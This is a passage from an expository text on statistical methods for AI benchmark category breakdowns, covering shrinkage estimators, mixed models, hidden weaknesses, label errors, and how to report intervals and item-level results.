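Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published the standard version of this method in 1979, for estimating incomes in small places. In the Fay-Herriot model, the prediction comes from a regression on known features of each category:

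$$z_i = \theta_i + e_i, \qquad \theta_i = x_i^{\top}\beta + v_i$$

The sampling error $e_i$ has variance $d_i$, which the analyst treats as known. The vector $x_i$ holds the features of category $i$, $\beta$ holds their coefficients, and $v_i$ is the category's own departure from the prediction, with variance $\sigma^2$. A useful feature for a benchmark is how well earlier models did in the category. If they did badly, the regression predicts a low score for the new model too, so a low score no longer looks like sampling error. Good features also reduce $\sigma^2$, which justifies giving the prediction more weight.

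Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of shrinkage on language models, reported in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They used four small models and a range of question-answering datasets, with categories defined by topic or task. For each dataset, they drew a sample that left some categories with as few as 10 questions, estimated accuracy in each category, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full dataset. They repeated this 1,000 times.

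On multiple-choice questions, the shrunken estimates had 30% lower squared error on average than the direct estimates, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller. An evaluator using direct estimates would need 43% more questions to get the same gain. The shrunken estimates' confidence intervals were 20% narrower on average, and most had at least 90% coverage. When every category had the same number of questions, squared error typically fell by 19% with 10 questions per category and by 14% with 50.

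Direct estimates were the most accurate on the text-generation tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Their typical error was 3.2 points, compared with 4.0 for the shrunken estimates and 14 for the regression predictions alone. In principle the weight $\gamma$ limits the influence of bad predictions, but the evaluator has to estimate it, and a small mistake in $\gamma$ noticeably increases the error when the direct estimates are already precise and the predictions are this poor.

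Fogliato and colleagues based their predictions on the models' confidence, the wording of the questions and a separate term for each model. Removing the wording made little difference, while removing the model terms or the confidence scores worsened the predictions most. The regression apparently captured more about how good each model was overall than about which topics were hard.

### What earlier models' results add

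Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, measured how much each source of information contributes. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 task types from five benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each sample contained 932 of the 9,324 questions, or about 27 per task type, and they drew 100 samples. Since phi-4's answers to all the questions were available, they could measure every error. (Their target was benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy.)

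They built up the estimate in steps:

- First they shrank the direct estimates toward the overall average.
- Next came a correction for individual items. If earlier models found the sampled questions easier than the rest of the task type, the correction lowers phi-4's estimate. It has the same form as PPI++, with earlier results in place of an LLM judge's verdicts.
- They then used the earlier models' average on each task type to predict phi-4's accuracy there.
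- Finally they added the category hierarchy, so that task types from the same benchmark share a common term and borrow mostly from one another.

The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, after each step for three kinds of earlier results. The first two are a single model's answers. The third, "historical difficulty", is the share of about 2,200 earlier models that got each question right.

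| Estimate | Math specialist | Small general model | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Shrunk toward the overall average | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| With item-level correction | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| With category-level prediction | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| With category hierarchy | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Pooling alone barely reduced the error, probably because the five benchmarks are so different, ranging from mathematics to following instructions, that their average is a poor guide to performance on any one task type. With all the additions and historical difficulty, the error fell to 5.9 points. Direct estimates from twice as many questions would have had an error of about 5.6 points. Average coverage stayed between 93% and 95%.

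The two single models' results on individual questions correlated about equally with phi-4's (0.31 and 0.33), but the general model was much more useful for predicting whole categories. The math specialist does well on mathematics and poorly at following instructions, so its category averages are a bad guide to another model's strengths. An earlier model with strengths and weaknesses similar to those of the model being evaluated is a better choice for this purpose.

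Someone who has already run every item in a small category can't expect the same gains, because no items remain for the item-level correction to use. If the target is generalized accuracy, the category-level prediction is also limited because the earlier models answered the same items. If those items happen to be easy, both the score and the prediction are too high, and averaging them doesn't remove the shared error.

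### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

The best combination varies by dataset, and an evaluator normally has no full set of results to check against. Kawano and colleagues therefore developed a form of cross-validation. They split each category's sampled items into five parts, fit an estimator to four of them, and compared its estimate with the plain average of the fifth. They repeated this for each part and averaged the squared differences.

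That average overstates the estimator's error, because the held-out part is small and noisy. With 27 labels, it contains five or six items. The first correction subtracts an estimate of this noise. The second deals with luck in the whole sample. If the 27 items are unusually easy, all five parts tend to be easy too, and an estimator that stays close to the sample average looks better than it is. For shrinkage with known variances, the second correction adds

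$$d\,(2\gamma - 1)$$

to the squared error. A direct estimate has $\gamma = 1$, so its score gets worse by $d$. An estimate that ignores the category's own data has $\gamma = 0$, and its score improves by the same amount.

They tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated 68,371 chatbot responses from 1 to 100. The categories were 63 combinations of language model and conversation type, with about 108 sampled ratings in each. Across 100 such samples, the estimators chosen by the corrected score had a typical error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 for direct estimates. Uncorrected cross-validation chose equally well but gave an error estimate four times too large, while the corrected score was within about 7% of the actual error on average. The corrections therefore matter a lot when deciding whether the estimates are good enough to use, though they make little difference when picking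 an estimator.

The improvement in PRISM may be hard to repeat elsewhere. One of the extra variables recorded whether the participant preferred the response to its alternatives, and preferred responses were rated 82 on average, compared with 54 for the others. Few evaluators have a variable so close to what they are measuring. With only an LLM judge's scores and the category hierarchy, the error was 1.9 points. The judge's scores correlated at only 0.40 with individual ratings but at 0.93 with category averages, so a judge that grades single responses poorly can still predict category averages well.

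### Categories that cross

Some breakdowns divide items by two attributes at once, such as subject and language. Twenty subjects in 12 languages make 240 categories, most of them tiny. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this situation, with people grouped by age, sex and race. In the benchmark example, the method would treat accuracy on law questions in Hindi as the sum of an overall level, an effect of law, an effect of Hindi and a remainder specific to that pair. Each kind of effect has its own variance, which determines how much the method shrinks it.

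SureMap sets these variances by minimizing Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the squared error from the observed averages and their sampling variances. SureMap therefore needs no held-out data. Most of the benefit came from the overall level and the single-attribute effects.

Several organizations testing the same model can also use the method to combine their results, and they need to share only their averages and group sizes. Khodak and colleagues tried this with a program that predicts incomes from census data, treating 50 US states and territories as separate organizations. With a tenth of the data, sharing cut the typical error by about half compared with direct estimates and helped in 48 of the 50.

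### Models that include item difficulty

The methods so far start from category averages. A mixed model works with individual answers instead, and estimates the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each model. A simple version with categories is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i + u_{i,c(j)} - b_j,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that model $i$ gets item $j$ right, $a_i$ is the model's overall ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $u_{i,c(j)}$ is the model's extra strength or weakness in the item's category. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A model with a 75% chance on an item of average difficulty has $a_i = 1.1$, and raising the difficulty by 1 lowers its chance to about 52%. The $b$ and $u$ terms are "random effects", meaning that each set comes from a common distribution whose spread the analyst estimates, so the fit shrinks them just as the Fay-Herriot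 model shrinks category scores.

Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the estimates were close to the ordinary averages, but the intervals were narrower, even compared with those from a method that averages repeated runs. The extra precision depends on assumptions about the data. One assumption in this simple version is that a hard item is harder for every language model by the same amount on the log-odds scale. A single difficulty value can't represent items that are easy for one developer's models but hard for everyone else's.

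NIST reports that the difficulty estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty ratings supplied by the GPQA question writers, so those ratings would be poor predictors in a Fay-Herriot model. The estimates can also help identify faulty questions.

Mixed models can also show whether a category needs more items or more runs. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacies task, their results on the tables task varied less across repeated runs of the same question but more from question to question. Repeated runs would therefore improve precision more on the fallacies task, while precision on the tables task depends more on the number of questions.

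*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting Bayesian versions of these models. A typical analysis nests benchmarks within domains and domains within models, so a result on one reasoning benchmark affects the estimate for another. The paper compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 items. The hierarchical analysis gave differences similar to those from ordinary tests, including a GPT-4o lead on a coding benchmark, where its interval was 47% to 53% and Claude's was 34% to 40%. With that many items per category, shrinkage changes the estimates little.

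The software is also meant for much smaller samples, where its settings need care. In one of the worked examples, the prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy. The two domains scored 47% and 84%, and with thousands of items, the data overrode the prior. In a category of 15 items, a spread of 0.1 would give the category's own score a weight of about 3% in its estimate.

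Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky with small categories. A model that gets 6 of 10 items right has an interval from 31% to 83%, which contains the interval of a model that gets 750 of 1,000 right. The two would count as equivalent even though the first could be 40 points worse.

A hierarchical analysis gives some protection against false findings when many categories are compared. If A and B were equally good in all 20 invented categories, the estimated $\sigma^2$ would be zero a little over half the time, and in those cases all 20 estimated gaps would shrink to the same value near zero. Some statisticians say that such an analysis needs no correction for multiple comparisons. But the protection depends on the prior, and unlike Holm's correction, the analysis doesn't guarantee a limit on the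 chance of a false finding.

In agent evaluations, a model often solves a task on every attempt or on none. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, the statistical model that best fit such data from the GAIA benchmark lets the chance of success vary more than a simple binomial model does.

### Whether shrinkage hides the weakness an evaluator is looking for

An evaluator may read a breakdown to find the one category where a model fails. Shrinkage assumes that such a category is unlikely and moves its score toward those of the other categories. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method understates differences between groups, which could make a system look fairer than it is.

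Suppose the model's true accuracy in the 15-item category is 45%, while the average across categories is still 75% and the spread is still 8 points. The shrunken estimate will then average about 65%, so a 30-point weakness looks like a 10-point one. The interval is also misleading. The next table shows how often a 95% interval around the shrunken estimate contains the true accuracy, with the standard errors fixed at 11.2 and 2.5 points.

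| True accuracy (average 75%) | Coverage with 15 items | Coverage with 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 67% | 98% | 95% |
| 59% | 72% | 92% |
| 51% | 20% | 87% |
| 45% | 3% | 81% |

Coverage averaged over all categories is still 95%, because a normal distribution with a spread of 8 points puts only about one category in twenty as far from the mean as 59% or 91%. Coverage is above 95% for typical categories and below it for unusual ones. Fogliato and colleagues point out that their intervals also guarantee coverage only on average, and that anyone who overlooks this could draw unsupported conclusions about a particular category.

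*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a lymphoma trial in which the new treatment cut the rate of progression or death by 34% overall. Among low-risk patients, the direct estimate, based on only that group's 40 events, was a 17% increase. Every shrunken estimate for the group was a reduction, ranging from 11% to 32% depending on the method and prior. The interval around the direct estimate ran from a 37% reduction to more than a doubling, so the data are too imprecise to show whether shrinkage removed a chance result or hid a real harm.

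In a simulation, the true effects are known, so estimates can be checked against them. Wolbers and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials, each with 25 overlapping subgroups, in which the drug worked for everyone except the patients in one subgroup.

| | Direct estimates | Shrunken estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Useless subgroup correctly ranked worst | 51% of trials | 63% to 67% |
| Coverage in the useless subgroup | 95% | 73% to 93% |
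| Coverage in whichever subgroup looked worst | 81% | 89% to 93% |

Shrinkage made it easier to identify the subgroup in which the drug had no effect, because small subgroups often look worst by chance and shrinkage reduces those false alarms. But it also made the estimate for that subgroup less accurate, so that the drug appeared to cut the risk there by 9% to 21%. Readers of a real trial don't know which subgroup the drug fails in, so they usually look at whichever seems worst, and the shrunken intervals were more reliable for that one.

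This only partly answers the objection, because the useless subgroup contained 30% of the patients and was far from the smallest. If all categories have the same sampling variance and shrink toward the same average, their order doesn't change, so shrinkage doesn't affect the search for the failing category. If the failing category is much smaller than the rest, shrinkage can make other categories look worse than it does. A score of 7 out of 15 (47%) becomes an estimate of 65%, while 180 out of 300 (60%) becomes 61%, so the larger category now looks worse.

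An evaluator looking for serious failures can rank categories by the probability that true accuracy is below some limit, rather than by estimated accuracy. With a limit of 55%, that probability is about 5% for the 15-item category and 0.4% for the 300-item one, so the small category ranks first again. Writing more items for the small category then makes sense. With 100 items, its own score would have a weight of 0.77 in the estimate.

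Changing the prior can also help. A normal prior treats a category 30 points below average as nearly impossible when the spread is 8 points, so the analysis attributes most of a very low score to bad luck. Heavy-tailed priors, such as the "horseshoe", assume that most categories are close to the prediction but allow a few to be far from it. Each category gets its own scale, so one with strong evidence of being different is shrunk little. In Wolbers and colleagues' simulations, switching from a normal prior to a horseshoe in the same kind of model raised the share of trials that identified the useless subgroup from 62% to 65%. The improvement was modest, and coverage in that subgroup was still only 73% to 81%. A category with only a handful of items rarely has strong enough evidence to avoid heavy shrinkage.

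If the analyst already had reason to expect a category to be unusual, they can leave it out of the pooling. Wolbers and colleagues suggest this for patient groups defined by a drug's biological target. A similar case in AI would be a type of harm for which the developer has added a special safeguard, since the model's behavior on other requests is then a poor guide to its behavior on that type. Direct estimates are also better for an analyst who decided in advance to look at a single category, because shrinkage minimizes the average error over all categories and may increase the error in that one.

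Shrinkage seems clearly worthwhile for a table of 20 scores that people will scan. A safety decision about one category should rely more on the direct interval, and a shrunken estimate near the average is not evidence that the category is safe.

### Why wrong labels survive shrinkage

Shrinkage reduces random error but cannot detect an error that affects the scores and the predictions alike. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in every category, 20% of the answer keys are wrong, and a wrong answer has a 10% chance of matching a wrong key. The expected score is then 64.4% in every category. Shrinkage pulls the observed scores toward 64.4%, not the true 80%, and narrows their intervals.

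Combining categories can even spread label error to a category whose labels are correct. If a 15-item category has no label errors, its expected score is the model's true accuracy of 80%. When that score gets the same weight of 0.34 and the other categories' average of 64.4% gets the rest, the estimate falls to about 70%.

Differences in label quality between categories also produce differences in score, which the analysis treats as real. It therefore overestimates $\sigma^2$ and shrinks the category estimates too little.

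Combining categories also fails to remove label errors that favor one model. If wrong answer keys give model A an undeserved 4-point lead in every category, the estimated gaps all shrink toward that false lead. With 1,200 items, 30% of them discordant, the average lead has a standard error of only 1.6 points, so the false advantage would look well established.

Biased sampling has the same effect. Kawano and colleagues sampled PRISM ratings so that responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as those the user preferred. The bias stayed about the same as they added ratings, and coverage fell well below 95%. An LLM judge's predictions couldn't fix this, because the human labels used to correct the judge came from the same biased sample.

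The evaluator therefore has to correct each category's score before shrinking it, and can do so if people check the labels on a random sample of items in each category. The corrected scores are noisier, so shrinkage helps them more, provided that $d$ includes the uncertainty of the correction. If nobody has checked any labels in a category, the evaluator can still use the other categories to make its estimate more precise, but has to assume that it shares their error rates, which may be very different from its own.

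## How to report a category breakdown

To apply the methods in the earlier sections, readers need the percentages, the number of items in each category, how often the two models disagreed, and some evidence that the labels are right. Published breakdowns often leave some of this out.

### What reports show now

Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, cites a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used any statistical test. AI companies now put error bars on their charts more often, but readers can't always tell what the bars mean. Scale AI's full leaderboard labels them only as a "range". Anthropic described some of its bars as computed "by bootstrap sampling within problems", which could mean a standard error or a confidence interval. Epoch AI labels its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. The only clearly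 labeled 95% intervals Arawjo found were from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Arawjo looked at recent charts informally, so these examples don't show how common each practice is.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organization had published a result. When several had, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. The audit did not count missing uncertainty intervals, but if two tests of the same model can differ that much, a category breakdown that omits the settings is hard to compare with any other.

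Government reports do better, but they don't all use the same kind of error bar. CAISI's bar charts for GLM-5.2 show standard errors. The exploit-development chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) shows 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same data. Both reports label their error bars, but a reader comparing the charts could easily conclude that the Kimi K3 results were much noisier.

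Some research papers give readers most of what they need. In *QuantEval*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on quantitative finance, using 660 knowledge questions, 855 reasoning problems and 60 coding tasks. They say gaps of one to three points in knowledge or reasoning may be within the uncertainty, which fits a 95% margin of about 3 points on each score. For the coding tasks, they say they interpret small differences cautiously.

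Kang and colleagues' coding results also show why one item count per category may not be enough. They measure how far a generated trading strategy's returns are from an expert's, but only for strategies that run. If a model's code runs on 20% of the 60 tasks, its average error comes from 12 items, which may be the 12 easiest, while a model whose code always runs is averaged over all 60. A report should therefore give the number of items behind each figure and compare two models on the items that both completed.

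### What official guidance asks for

The most relevant official document is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST released it as a draft on January 30, 2026, and in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by March 31. By early December, NIST's news page had announced no final version. The newest item there was another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

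The AI 800-2 draft asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the reporting section in more detail:

- Practice 3.1 covers statistical analysis. It names two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's responses and the sampling of test items, and warns that the analysis may not account for others, such as the format of the prompt.
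- Practice 3.2 covers sharing details and data. It suggests that evaluators consider reporting item-level results as well as averages, and it treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice.
- Practice 3.3 asks evaluators to qualify their claims.

This advice is sound, but an interval that includes both sources of variation in Practice 3.1 still doesn't account for wrong answer keys or judge errors, so a breakdown needs separate entries for them. Allowing either standard errors or confidence intervals also permits mismatches like the one between CAISI's two charts.

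The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine national governments and the European Union, can't yet point evaluators to a finished standard either. Its *Best Practice* (July 2026) still links to the AI 800-2 draft. The document recommends using power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough items, and checking automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. It doesn't cover how to interpret results.

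### A filled-in row for the law category

The next table shows the entries a full report would include for the law category. A published breakdown would have a row for each category and a column for each entry. The category and all its figures are invented. The audit and expert agreement figures are new, and the rest come from the earlier examples.

| Entry | Law (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
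| Items | 60 unrelated items, one run each, both models scored on all 60 |
| Scores, with 95% intervals | A 75% (63% to 84%), B 60% (47% to 71%) |
| Paired gap, with 95% interval | A leads by 15 points (1 to 29) |
| Discordant items | Only A right on 14, only B right on 5 (mid-p = 0.041) |
| Correction for multiple comparisons | 20 categories compared; not significant after Holm's correction; simultaneous interval −6 to 36 points |
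| Shrunken gap | 10 points (about 0 to 20) |
| Audited label errors | 1 of 20 randomly chosen keys wrong, or 5% (1% to 24%) |
| Agreement between experts | Same answer on 18 of the 20 audited items (90%); alpha 0.87 |
| Judge's $J$ | No judge used; responses matched to the answer key |
| Label changes that would reverse the result | 5 to put B ahead; 1 to raise the uncorrected mid-p above 0.05 |

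A careful author could report this row by writing, "A scored 15 points higher than B on 60 law items, but we compared 20 categories, and a gap this large in one of them could easily be due to chance."

A report should give an interval for the audit's error rate, as it does for the scores. Suppose the experts corrected the wrong key and neither model's score changed. That leaves 40 unchecked keys. Two of them would be wrong at the observed rate of 5%, but nine or ten would be wrong at the upper limit of 24%. Five wrong keys could put B ahead, but only if all five favored A, so a reversal is unlikely unless the errors are systematic. An author who wants to rule it out should have experts check the 19 discordant items blind, and should state in the report which items the experts checked.

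If an LLM judge had graded the responses, the row would have to include a separate $J$ for each model and the number of human grades used to estimate it. A $J$ of 0.6 from 20 human grades has a standard error of about 0.2, so leaving out the number of grades would make the estimate look much more certain than it is.

### Which error bars to draw

If the error bars show standard errors, A's bar in law runs from 69% to 81% and B's from 54% to 66%. The bars don't overlap, so A looks clearly better. If the bars show 95% intervals, they overlap, and many readers would conclude that there is no difference. The paired comparison gives a borderline result, which neither chart shows.

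Standard-error bars are more misleading than 95% intervals because they miss the true value about one time in three, yet Arawjo argues that people read them as near certainty. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their standard-error bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16. If their 95% intervals just touch, it is about 0.006, so checking whether 95% intervals overlap is a conservative test. Arawjo recommends 95% intervals as the default, always with a label, which seems right for single scores. A caption such as "95% Wilson intervals, 60 items per category, one run" fits on one line.

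A chart that compares two models should show the gap between them, with one point and one interval for each category and a line at zero. For law, the interval from 1 to 29 points would sit just to the right of the line. A chart of all 20 categories should use simultaneous intervals, because readers will look for the category that stands out.

Error bars with hard ends also encourage people to treat everything inside as possible and everything outside as impossible. Arawjo cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher in which people drew more accurate conclusions from bars that fade out gradually, and proposes a version for AI evaluations that is solid up to the 95% limits and fades through the 99% and 99.9% limits. The experiments used a different gradient, which assumes normally distributed errors, so they support this design only indirectly.

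### When to merge or withhold a small category

Merging categories narrows the interval, but the result then describes the combined group. In law, A alone is correct on 14 items and B alone on 5. In medicine, the counts are 12 and 7. Combined, they are 26 and 12 on 120 items, which gives A a lead of 11.7 points with an interval from 2 to 22. This is useful to someone choosing a model for professional work in general, but a law firm learns less about law from it than the narrower interval suggests.

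Evaluators who merge categories into groups should choose the groups before they see the results. With 20 categories there are 190 ways to merge two, and someone who tries them all will find a pair with a striking gap. The groups should also make sense to a reader who hasn't seen any scores. Law and medicine might make sense together as "professional subjects", but law and organic chemistry would not.

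If no sensible group exists, the evaluator can calculate the minimum detectable gap and leave out the comparison if that gap is too large to be useful. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge picks the best of four responses. The examples fall into five categories of 159 to 495. The paper gives 95% intervals for overall accuracy in the main text and for each category in an appendix.

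For methods that needed tuning, they held out a fifth of the examples, about 340, as a test set. Overall accuracy on that set has a 95% margin of around 4 points. If the split kept the proportions of the full set, the smallest category, on following precise instructions, would have about 32 held-out examples. Its margin at 50% accuracy would be 17 points, and if two methods disagreed on 30% of the examples, the minimum detectable gap would be about 27 points. A test set of this size can usefully support only one overall interval. On the full set, a breakdown is useful because averaging eight verdicts raised accuracy in the precise-instructions category from 34% to 49%.

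Lail and Markham were also missing some results because a content filter blocked some of the requests. They repeated their main comparison on the 1,710 examples that the compared methods had in common, and the overall gain was 11.9 points either way. Category results could still be affected, because a filter for harmful content could remove far more examples from a safety category than from mathematics. A breakdown should therefore list the missing items by category.

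A report can give a category's counts even when the sample is too small to compare models. If a model complied with 3 of 22 requests for help with harassment, readers should know that, even though 22 requests are too few to rank the model against others. Writing "3 of 22" instead of "13.6%" clearly shows the sample size. Reporting every count also matters because if developers could omit any category with fewer than 30 items, they would have a reason to keep the categories where their models do badly small.

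### When to show direct and shrunken estimates together

A table with categories of very different sizes should show both the direct and the shrunken estimates, because readers will scan it for extremes and the smallest categories produce most of them. The direct estimate should come first, since it depends only on the category's own items. The shrunken estimate needs a label that people outside statistics can understand, such as "adjusted using the other categories".

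In law, A's direct lead is 15 points and its shrunken lead is 10. Reporting both shows that a third of the lead disappears when the estimate also uses results from the other categories. A reader who sees only the 10 can't tell whether A did moderately well in law or very well on very few items.

The second column, which gives the shrunken estimates, adds less when the categories are all the same size. With only five or six categories, the shrinkage is too unreliable for the main table. For a category that a safety team will act on, the shrunken estimate belongs in a footnote.

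### Why item-level results matter

Suppose a report gives only the totals for law, 45 right answers out of 60 for A and 36 for B. Those totals don't determine the number of discordant items. If B got nothing right that A missed, the split is 9 to 0 and the mid-p value is 0.002. If B got all 15 of the items A missed, the split is 24 to 15 and the mid-p value is about 0.15. The same published scores could therefore be strong evidence that A is better, or hardly any.

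A file with one row per item and one column per model lets readers compare any pair of models, regroup the items, or rescore everything when someone finds an error in the answer key. For two models and 1,200 items, the file contains 2,400 zeros and ones. Jin and Zhu, for example, listed which results changed, which made it possible to calculate a standard error for the 23-point change between two database agents.

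The file should also include results from repeated runs. The Princeton University comment points out that an agent with a 70% success rate may always fail the same 30% of tasks, or may fail different ones on each run. A developer can look for the cause of the failures only if the same tasks fail each time. The average is the same in both cases, so the comment asks NIST to recommend reporting how much each task's results vary between runs.

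Evaluators can publish item-level data without revealing the questions or answers, because the file needs only an item number, a category and the results. This addresses the usual objection, that publication could leak the questions into training data and so raise later models' scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions and answers private to reduce this risk. Outsiders then can't check the answer key, so a published audit is more important for a private benchmark.

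A report also needs to state the benchmark version, subset and metric for each score. Reuel and colleagues cite a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their system traces the figure to Artificial Analysis and identifies the version as MATH-500, the subset as one labeled advanced math, and the metric as accuracy. Another report could use the name "MATH" for a different subset, and the two scores would not be comparable.

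### Three sentences rewritten

The sentences on the left are invented but typical. The versions on the right use results from earlier examples.

| Overconfident | What the data support |
|---|---|
| "Model A specializes in law." | "A led B by 15 points in law and by 5 points elsewhere. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 24 points, so law may be no different from the other subjects." |
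| "The model reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks." | "The model refused all 30 requests, each tried once. It might still comply with up to 11% of similar requests." |
| "The update made no type of harm worse." | "No category got significantly worse after correction. With 60 requests in each, the test would miss a 20-point increase in one category more than half the time." |

The claim about law presents a lead in one category as unusual. The claim about cyberattacks generalizes about the model from a perfect score on a small sample. The words "each tried once" matter because an attacker can ask again. In the last row, the original treats a lack of significant results as proof of safety, while the new version gives the size of harm that could have gone unnoticed.

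The rewritten sentences are longer, and a press officer would probably shorten them. The shortest versions that don't overstate the results include the number of questions or requests: "A did better on our 60 law questions", "the model refused all 30 requests", and "we found no significant increase with 60 requests per category".

### The cost, and a minimum version

An evaluator might object that this takes a lot of work and that hardly anyone will read it. There is some evidence for this. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists for documenting AI systems have never been widely adopted, partly because filling them in repeats work done for other documents. By their standard, the typical benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation it should have. A ten-entry form for every category could easily be left mostly blank.

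The entries take very different amounts of work. Software can compute the intervals, discordant counts, corrections and reversal counts from the item-level file in seconds. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review for the 2026 ICLR conference, also argues that the statistical tools already exist and that adoption is uneven.

Human checking takes the most work. If two experts each spend ten minutes on 20 answer keys in each of 20 categories, the audit takes about 130 hours. The benchmark's owner has to do this only once, and every later comparison can use the result. An AI agent like Jin and Zhu's, at 44 cents per item, could screen all 1,200 items for about $530, though people would still have to review its flags and a sample of the items it passed. Calibrating a judge has to be repeated, because each new model needs its own human grades.

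Most readers will look only at the main table, so it has to include the item counts and intervals. The rest can go in a separate file. Few people will check it, but one careful outsider with the data can find an error that affects everyone who relied on the headline results.

A minimum version needs four numbers for each category:

| Category (invented) | Items | A right | B right | Only A right |
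|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 60 | 45 | 36 | 14 |

These four numbers and the number of categories are enough to calculate every statistic in the full row except the shrunken gap. B alone was right on 36 − (45 − 14) = 5 items, which gives the discordant split, the paired gap, its interval, the p-value and the number of label changes that would put B ahead. With ten models there are 45 pairs, so the last column becomes impractical and the item-level file has to replace it.

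Below the table, the report should state how many categories the evaluator compared, what any error bars represent, who or what graded the responses, and whether anyone has checked the labels. If nobody has audited the answer key, saying so is acceptable and much more useful than leaving the entry blank.

The minimum version is enough for a table that people will only browse. If a report's summary mentions a category, or someone will make a safety decision based on it, that category should get the full row, including the human checks. If the summary mentions two of 20 categories, auditing those two takes about 13 hours, compared with 130 for all 20.
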